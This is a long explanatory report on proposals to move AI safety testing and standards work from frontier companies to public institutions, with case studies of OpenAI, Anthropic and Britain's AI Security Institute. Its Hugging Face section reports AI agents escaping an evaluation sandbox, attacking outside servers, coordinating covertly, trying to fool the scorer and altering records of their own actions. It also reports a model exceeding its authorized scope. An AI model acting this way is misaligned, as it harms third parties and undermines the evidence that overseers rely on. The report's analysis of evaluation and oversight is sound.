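# Moving AI safety and standards research from companies to public institutions

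## What the proposal is and who does the research now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A handful of companies build these models, employ many of the people who study how they could cause harm, and run most of the tests before release. Since at least 2021, researchers, think tanks and, more recently, the heads of the companies have proposed moving some of this work to public bodies, which governments set up and fund. Some proposals would add a modest amount of public money to existing work, while others would give the company that built a model no say in deciding whether it is safe.

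### Terms

Safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to make that harm less likely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical example from Anthropic. Researchers there studied why language models tell users what they want to hear. They found that a likely cause is training on human ratings, because people sometimes rate a persuasive, agreeable answer above a correct one.

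Standards research is work on how to measure risk and which tests, thresholds and safeguards should count as adequate. For example, someone has to decide how much help with a biological weapon a model can give a novice before its developer must add protections.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that triggered extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the model could advise novices on making bioweapons. Anthropic both tested the model and wrote the rule requiring safeguards after such a result. The stronger proposals would end this double role.

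An audit checks a company's models, security or procedures against stated criteria and ends in a judgment. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends an annual audit in which an outside firm would check whether a large developer had followed its own published safety framework.

How much these checks can reveal depends on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, a tester can also examine its internal workings, above all the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A dangerous answer in a black-box test shows that the model can give one, but if none appears, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the right prompt was never tried. The Federation of American Scientists memo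 notes that certain evaluations need the full weights, which means running the model on the tester's own machines and accepting a risk of theft.

Much of what evaluators want is access to training code, internal tools and staff they can question. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote in October 2026 that outsiders running experiments would ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI's arrangements with METR and three other assessors the next month gave them less access than that, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

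### Who does the research now

Strauss and colleagues tried to count the safety and reliability research produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most records came from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and the team added research that Anthropic and OpenAI had published on their own websites. They searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", which removed roughly half the papers, then used an OpenAI language model to filter out around two thirds of the rest. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. For most of the analysis, they credited each institution for a paper in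 proportion to its share of the authors.

By number of papers the universities come out ahead, with 795 on safety and reliability against the companies' 383 (before the adjustment for authorship). Citations, the number of times other works refer to a paper, reverse the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. In generative AI research as a whole the companies lead in citations as a group, although Stanford has more than either OpenAI or Anthropic:

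| Adjusted for authorship | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google DeepMind alone accounts for 69,453 of those citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. Companies wrote about a third of the papers in this sample, and other researchers cited those papers most. The common statement that companies do most AI safety research therefore needs qualifying.

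Companies and universities both publish little research on the high-stakes uses and risks of AI systems already on the market. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words that signal these topics, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found matches in 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. Six company papers dealt with behavioral matters such as persuasion and flattery, and no paper in either group covered addiction or the attachments people form to chatbots. Four papers in the whole database addressed moderation and filtering, the safeguards that surround a model once it is part of a product.

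Strauss and colleagues largely blame commercial motives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence of harm that may end up in a lawsuit. They also blame a school of thought that puts remote catastrophes ahead of present damage. Commercial motives can only be part of the explanation, though, because the universities had no product to protect and did barely better. The paper's point that user logs and incident reports stay inside the companies seems a more convincing explanation for the universities. A public institute with no more access than a university would probably have the same gaps in its research.

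Counting papers misses a good deal of research. The dataset excludes system cards, in which companies report their tests of new models, so it lacks the evaluations closest to a release decision. It also lacks research that companies keep to themselves, which may have increased. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps on purpose. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies had published most of their research until perhaps five years earlier, and that this had helped outsiders audit systems for safety.

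The sample also extends beyond frontier models. Its search terms include "BERT", a small language model from 2018, and a university paper on a system of that size counts the same as a study of the newest Claude. The medical category relies on words like "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss papers about patients or diagnosis, and the 4 and 6 percent figures are likely to be too low. The data also omit the citations of one OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters, so the omission understates the companies' lead. Citations measure attention and don't show whether an employer shaped or withheld a result. Because the sample includes no government institute, the count also can't show whether a public body would do the work better.

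### Four versions of the proposal

People who speak of moving safety work into public institutions may mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Public funding: government pays for safety research at universities, public laboratories or new institutes. The companies carry on with their own research and their own decisions.
2. Public testing: a public body tests the companies' models and reports what it finds.
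3. Public standards: a public body decides which tests a model must pass, at what threshold, and what safeguards count as adequate. The companies may still run the tests.
4. Full transfer: companies no longer judge their own safety. An institution outside them tests the model, applies the standard and can stop a release.

Actual proposals combine these, and a government could adopt public testing without setting a standard that models must meet. Full transfer is the largest step because it is the only one that takes the final say away from companies.

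The case for public funding is a standard economic argument. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because everyone shares the benefit while the company that takes precautions bears the cost. Each developer can then wait for others to pay. This argument does not settle who should run the tests, and Blomquist and colleagues do not recommend a policy.

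### Proposals from 2021 to 2025

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a cautious case for public testing. They wanted governments to measure AI systems continuously and to keep the core data and tools in-house, with outside researchers as subcontractors. They predicted that companies would otherwise fund their own measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests, and that industry might capture the standards and "mark their own work".

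Whittlestone and Clark's main precedent was a 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. NIST examined more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups. The precedent is real, but a face-recognition test has a known right answer for every photograph, which a test of whether a model would deceive its operators lacks. Whittlestone and Clark also ruled out any access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer gets. Customer-level access may have looked like enough in 2021, but that limit would exclude the white-box evaluations and nearly everything METR asked for five years later.

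By 2023 the ambitions had grown. The economist Samuel Hammond called for a joint public-private project in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave it five functions:

- It would bring the heads of the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.
- With their help it would build government-owned data centers cut off from outside networks.
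- It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and would require risky models to undergo training and testing in secure facilities.
- It would let outside scientists study the insides of large models.
- It would train models for the government's own use.

How much of this applied would depend on which of three risk tiers the work fell into. Companies could continue low-risk work without interference. For models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans, accept testing and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centers, under official oversight.

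For that top tier, Hammond's proposal comes close to full transfer, though company staff would still do much of the work. He also wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than the market would build, to study the danger early and under controlled conditions. None of the four versions requires this. A reader who worries mainly about the speed of AI progress could accept the oversight he proposed but oppose building those models.

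The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed a publicly funded laboratory in the same year under the placeholder name Sentinel. Sentinel would develop ways to inspect and contain advanced systems, and would assess frontier AI without advancing it. The institute argued that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI, so regulation is itself a research problem and the same people should research AI and regulate it. Companies would share code and other details of their models, at first under voluntary pledges and perhaps later under law. Within five years, Sentinel was to grow into an international regulator that sets standards.

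The institute set demanding conditions for the laboratory: freedom to hire and spend outside normal civil service rules, a technical expert in charge, and enough money to work at the cutting edge. Its yardstick for funding was DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year before DeepMind merged with Google's other AI team. It thought having no laboratory would be better than having one too small to matter. Later in 2023, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed the AI Security Institute.

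Two more proposals followed in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes expanding the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, known at the time as CAISI, into a publicly funded center that both tests models and researches how to control them. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a short proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the clearest statement of full transfer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks.) Governments would fund companies that worked only on safety and could not build AGI themselves. The companies would have a charter like a central bank's to protect them from daily politics, and they could audit projects, order fixes and block unsafe deployments. The proposal called for national companies by 2026 and mandatory worldwide certification by 2030. The first of those dates has nearly passed.

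The argument is that a firm with no model to sell has no reason to cut corners. The proposal concedes that the best researchers work for the developers and that blocking a release requires legal authority. A less obvious difficulty is that safety research and capability research overlap. Blomquist and colleagues also say that some safety measures may advance capabilities or even require advanced ones. This overlap counts against a strict rule that safety companies must never build models.

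### Statements from 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, a day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill in Congress (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI wants public testing to be compulsory for the most capable models before release, and it wants the US center to write standards for outside assessors and certify them. But the center could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and then decide for itself what to do. If the center missed a legal deadline, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded center would miss its deadlines, so developers would no longer have to wait for its tests before releasing their models.

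In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body would move the judgment from each company to the companies as a group, not to a public institution.

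The strongest statement from a developer came on November 30, from Anthropic's chief executive: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models;
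- embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

This combines public standards with the decisive element of full transfer, because government would make the final decision on a release. Anthropic would keep its own safety researchers. The same day, OpenAI's founders argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Their proposal also counts as public standards if a government sets the limits.

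Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports the main objection to Amodei's plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, because the largest companies can afford fixed compliance costs that would put smaller ones out of business. The objection concerns who must comply, and OpenAI had tried to address it in its June text by limiting mandatory tests to the most capable systems.

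Opinions outside the industry span the whole range of proposals. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* calls for independent testing with money from government and philanthropy, a mild form of public funding. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion piece, comes close to full transfer. It argues that no developer should sell shares to the public until Congress has enacted licensing, independent evaluation and a legal power to halt dangerous work. Two articles go further and call for nationalization: *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published in October. State ownership differs from all four versions of the proposal, and it would not by itself separate those who evaluate AI from those who build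 it, since the same government would do both.

### Claims in dispute

Supporters of a transfer hold that a company with a model to sell cannot credibly judge its safety, while critics such as Sacks expect the biggest companies to shape any public regime to their own advantage. Krueger testified that the companies have far more of the talent because they pay much higher salaries. The Tony Blair Institute had already argued that a public laboratory with enough money and freedom could recruit the best. Supporters also want a legal right to see what employees see. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's agreement with one of its assessors lets the company withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI wants public evaluations to have a deadline, after which a model can be released even if its evaluation is unfinished, whereas Amodei wants the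 law to slow development. OpenAI maintains that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central management of the technology, and the Technology Policy Institute, in *AI Governance* (2026), prefers a privately endowed institute because it considers government bodies politically fragile.

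## Safety teams inside OpenAI and Anthropic

When a company releases a model early, it collects the revenue, but if the model then causes a disaster, other people suffer most of the harm. Supporters of moving safety and standards research to public institutions base much of their argument on this mismatch. A short calculation shows when the mismatch matters, and the recent records of OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how well it describes companies' behavior.

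### The conflict of interest as a calculation

Suppose a company gains G by releasing a model now instead of waiting for more safety work. The early release adds a probability p of an accident that would cost society H. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation would make the company bear a share s of that cost. If it cares only about money, it releases early when G exceeds p × s × H. The public bears the whole cost, so it would want the company to wait if G is less than p × H.

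Suppose, with invented figures, that a release brings a gain G of $500 million and has a probability p of 1 percent of causing harm H of $100 billion, and that the company expects to pay a share s of 10 percent of any harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain, so the public would wait. The company expects to pay only $100 million of that, so it comes out $400 million ahead by releasing. It would agree with the public only if it expected to pay at least $500 million, which means s would have to be at least one half. Courts would struggle to make a company pay that much after a disaster, because victims have to prove what caused it and a bankrupt company stops paying.

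With the other figures fixed, the company releases the model whenever p is below 5 percent, and the public would rather wait whenever p is above 0.5 percent, so they disagree only between those two values. A company that holds back a very dangerous model may therefore be acting in its own interest, and its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if p were 1 or 2 percent.

The company runs the safety tests used to estimate p, and the estimate can be wrong without anyone lying. If the true figure is 1 percent and a hurried team reads an ambiguous result as 0.4 percent, the release looks right even by the public's standard.

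Competition makes the problem worse. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that customer demand or fear of costly regulation may give companies some profit motive for safety, but he argues that a race can distort how they weigh costs against benefits. A company loses more by waiting when a rival will take its customers, so G rises. A rival can also lower p, the probability of harm that this particular release adds, because waiting removes little of the danger if another company is about to release something equally dangerous. This gives the company a genuine reason to go ahead, which only an authority over all the companies could remove.

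The calculation leaves out the benefit to people who would use the model. If early access were worth another $600 million to them, the total benefit would be $1.1 billion and the public should want the release too. The calculation also omits employees who care about safety for its own sake, and any harm a model does inside the company before release.

A public body would have its own bias, toward caution. Officials who approve a harmful model take the blame, but few people notice the benefits lost when officials delay a safe one. Suppose a model would bring $500 million in benefits and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release is worthwhile. Officials who counted all of the expected harm but only a tenth of the benefits would weigh $100 million against $50 million and block the model. They would approve it only if the chance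 of harm were below 0.05 percent, while the public would want it released at any chance below 0.5 percent. If officials got no credit for benefits, they would block any model that carried any risk.

Moving the decision to government could therefore replace too much haste with too much delay. Delay is preferable to haste when the model could cause irreversible harm, but not when it would have saved lives. However, a government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead may also press officials to move quickly.

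### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems follow human intent. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period. The promise ran against OpenAI's commercial interest because safety researchers compete for compute, or processing power, with the people who build products.

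OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's and Leike's resignations, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever's farewell was friendlier, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated it the promised compute. They were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's public statement.

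OpenAI can partly defend itself by pointing to the wording of the pledge. The company promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as it bought more chips. The announcement also called the team OpenAI's chief bet and said that many other teams would contribute, so some of the compute might have gone elsewhere in the company. Outsiders could check this only if they knew how OpenAI divided its computers among its projects. Legislators can inspect a public laboratory's budget, although they can also cut it.

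In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Platformer reported that in February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team formed in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission.

None of this proves that OpenAI does less safety research than it did in 2023. When a company dissolves a team, the researchers may continue the same work under another manager, and OpenAI still publishes detailed research on how its models misbehave. But the researchers lose a budget that the company has publicly promised and a leader whose main job is to argue for safety.

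### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, several of them because they wanted a company more focused on safety. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself and first published in 2023, included a promise to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on safety roadmaps that set out Anthropic's plans and on published reports about the risks of its models.

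A defender of the change to Anthropic's pledge can argue that if a competitor is close behind and will not stop, a pause would set Anthropic back a great deal and make the world only slightly safer. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is large enough and its safeguards adequate. In a close race, the condition for pausing may never be met. A pledge is also less credible once the company that made it has shown that it will rewrite the terms when they become burdensome, even if it does so openly.

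Felstead treats the race as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all took care, but each gains by taking less care than the others. One remedy he lists is an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. American antitrust law makes this difficult, because competitors who agree to stop developing a product may be illegally restricting output. Even a small chance of prosecution could deter companies. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows, and Felstead proposes legislation to protect such cooperation.

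If a government ordered every company to pause, no company would fall behind the others or need to make a deal with a competitor. That is consistent with Amodei's support in November for a legal power to block unsafe models, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if its competitors did not.

### Pauses in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that companies will sometimes accept a large commercial cost. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, it delayed training runs. On August 18 it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI stopped another run after an agent got past limits on internet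 access, and then paused other training of its most capable models.

Late that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is how in-house testing should work. The company's staff found a problem before the model was released, and management gave up a flagship product.

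Two explanations are consistent with the calculation, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is right. The danger may have been so obvious that even a selfish company would have stopped, or s may have risen. By late August the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI over the July break-in and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A second accident would have hurt OpenAI far more than the first. If that was the reason, the threat of public enforcement improved the company's decision without any official running a test.

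The public also does not hear about borderline results that a company decides to accept, although it does hear when a company holds back a model, or at least it did this time. A company's interests are most likely to differ from the public's when it accepts a borderline result.

### What the companies report about their own tests

Published test results could fill some of that gap if companies reported them fully. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews what six developers had disclosed and calls for two kinds of test results for each model. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its refusals. Tests with safeguards show how well the refusals withstand attempts to bypass them. A model with dangerous knowledge can look safe because it refuses every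 dangerous request, but its safety then depends entirely on those refusals.

OpenAI did best, reporting detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested versions of Claude that seldom refused, but did not say how often they refused or report how the finished models performed. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place, although customers could remove the safeguards from some Gemini models by retraining them. Meta's disclosure on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 was one vague sentence. Bowen and colleagues found no detailed evaluation of either kind from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

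The review dates from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced every one it covers, but the variation between companies is still useful. All of these companies had a reason to play down danger, yet OpenAI reported far more than Meta did. Much of the difference must come from company policy and the lack of a common rule. A public standards body could supply that rule without testing anything itself. Bowen and colleagues want companies to be required to give approved government bodies the results of tests run without safeguards. Outside testers, including the British institute, had mostly examined models with their safeguards on, perhaps because the companies gave them no other versions.

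### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to investigate an attack by its own AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions on their own. It had been running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced the usual safeguards to see what they could do. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's internal systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

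OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On July 5 OpenAI's security team opened an incident, then repaired the affected system and let the evaluations resume. The managers in charge did not know about the message board or see what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
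- Between July 11 and 13 the attack on Hugging Face was at its height.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found out that its own agents had done it, and it said so publicly a day later.

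At first OpenAI explained little. Fortune (2026) described a "litany of questions" from safety researchers that week, including 13 points from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. By July 29 OpenAI (2026) had announced that METR and Redwood would carry out an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Greenblatt became one of the three investigators.

Both reports came out on August 26. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and covered the incident from the events before the attack to the repairs afterward. OpenAI admitted that in one training run for the research model, agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It also admitted that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

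Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out information, most importantly the instructions its researchers had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report omitted the agents' messages to one another, although the company quoted several in a blog post the same day.

In the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

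Their main contribution was to correct the reported motive. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to the test, as the first accounts said. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task, but they then worried that the scorer would recognize these answers as cheating. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for credentials, and some also tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI added that its scorer never made the check they feared, so the effort gained them nothing.

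The correction matters for any public or private institution that tests models. An agent that tampers with scorers and logs does more damage than one that steals the answers to a test, because it undermines the evidence that every evaluator relies on.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Brundage already had experience of OpenAI when he wrote this, and the July investigation supported the warning at least on scope. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the joint report, explains that OpenAI defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13. This excluded the message boards in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement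 also excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its contents.

The arrangement looks better on publication. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR and Redwood took no payment and called the access an excellent precedent.

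The investigators still had much less than METR had asked for a few weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behavior and search the training data for similar cases, and it thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The investigators had six days and a set of transcripts, from which they could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave. Only OpenAI explained how training had produced the behavior and gave an assurance that its repairs would work, although it says it had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the break-in.

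A public body with legal powers could have chosen its own dates and questions, but it may not have prevented the attack. The failures before July 11 look more like inattention than greed, since people at OpenAI saw the signs and did not connect them. An agency with nobody inside the company would not have seen them. Testing before release would not have helped either, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. European law has the same weakness, because its duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

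In this case, the argument for compulsory reporting is stronger than the one for a public testing laboratory. OpenAI promptly admitted its part once it knew, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models only in the weeks that followed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

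### Why safety research may need to sit beside training

OpenAI's explanation of the incident also shows what in-house researchers can do that outsiders usually can't. To trace the behavior's source, its staff searched the records of a training run and measured how often agents had probed their surroundings as the run went on. Someone with only the finished model would have seen the behavior without learning that training had rewarded it. METR would like to go further and retrain models with parts of the data removed, to see which parts cause the behavior. That takes the training code, the data and a great deal of compute. If the experiment reveals a fix, only the developer can apply it to the next run.

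OpenAI's Superalignment plan is a useful test of how much safety research could move to public institutions. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. The plan had several parts with very different needs. OpenAI did not discuss who else might do them, so the last column is inferred from the access each part requires.

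| Part of the plan | What it requires | What an outside body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems | Capable models and human judges | Most of it, with a customer's access |
| Search automatically for bad behavior | A model to run, preferably without safeguards | All of it, if the company supplies that version |
| Search a model's internal workings for signs of trouble | The weights | All of it, on the company's machines or with a secure copy |
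| Train misaligned models on purpose, to see if the tests catch them | Training code and a lot of compute | Smaller models alone, frontier models with the company's help |
| Build the results into the next model | Control of the training run | Set a requirement and check that the company met it |

A government scientist with the right access to the model could do the first three parts of this work. The fourth depends mainly on money. OpenAI thought the whole effort deserved a fifth of its 2023 compute, which suggests how much a public laboratory would have to buy or borrow to take it over. Speed is also an obstacle, because an in-house team can try a fix while a model is still training, while an outside team may have to negotiate for access first.

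In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend housing the continuous testing of AI capabilities outside the companies. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They would still leave it to the companies to measure how far AI systems are taking over AI research, which could be an early sign of very rapid progress. The companies can see this directly, whereas outsiders would have to guess from indirect evidence. But a company may not want to share figures that could help its competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing them through agreements among the companies or a government scheme.

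Working close to model training did not protect OpenAI in May and June, even though its own staff saw the warning signs. It does help researchers find the cause of a problem and test a fix. Someone else can decide whether the fix is good enough, provided they can see the evidence. Government would also need to separate these roles, because a public laboratory that designed a fix would have a reason to approve it.

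## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government, already employs scientists who study the dangers of frontier AI and test companies' models before release. It is the closest existing equivalent of the public laboratory that the Tony Blair Institute called for in 2023. AISI is not a regulator and cannot require companies to hand over a model, impose a standard or stop a release, so its first three years give some idea of what a public body can do with expertise alone.

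### Origins and place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023 at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments soon copied it. It was meant to work like a startup inside government, and it recruited from companies as well as universities. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined from Google DeepMind as chief scientist but has since left that post. Narayan (2026), speaking as the minister responsible for the institute, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff.

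In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus more on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Despite the narrower name, the institute also studied other subjects, including how chatbots persuade people and whether humans can keep control of advanced systems.

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the technology department that housed AISI and moved the institute into his new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. An institute this close to the prime minister can get a warning heard quickly, but it has none of a central bank's legal independence from politicians. Some proposals for public safety bodies treat that independence as essential.

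In his speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws against child labor had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is only half right because AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no law to enforce. It does have many more people than the inspectorate, which had far too few.

### Tests of hacking ability

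AISI uses 95 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty to measure skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking into websites. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed around 50 percent.

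A model that does well on separate tasks may still fail to carry out a whole attack. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to work through by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. AISI tested Mythos Preview on it in April. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

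By December AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the small, weakly defended network in The Last Ones, and its designers had not planted any route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first try and in all 11 runs after that. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

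Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI attached many caveats to these results, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards and that the network had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. More importantly, a mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, so they in effect began partly inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test outside and inside starting points separately. For now, the results are good evidence that a model can move through a hardened network from within, but weaker evidence that it can get in.

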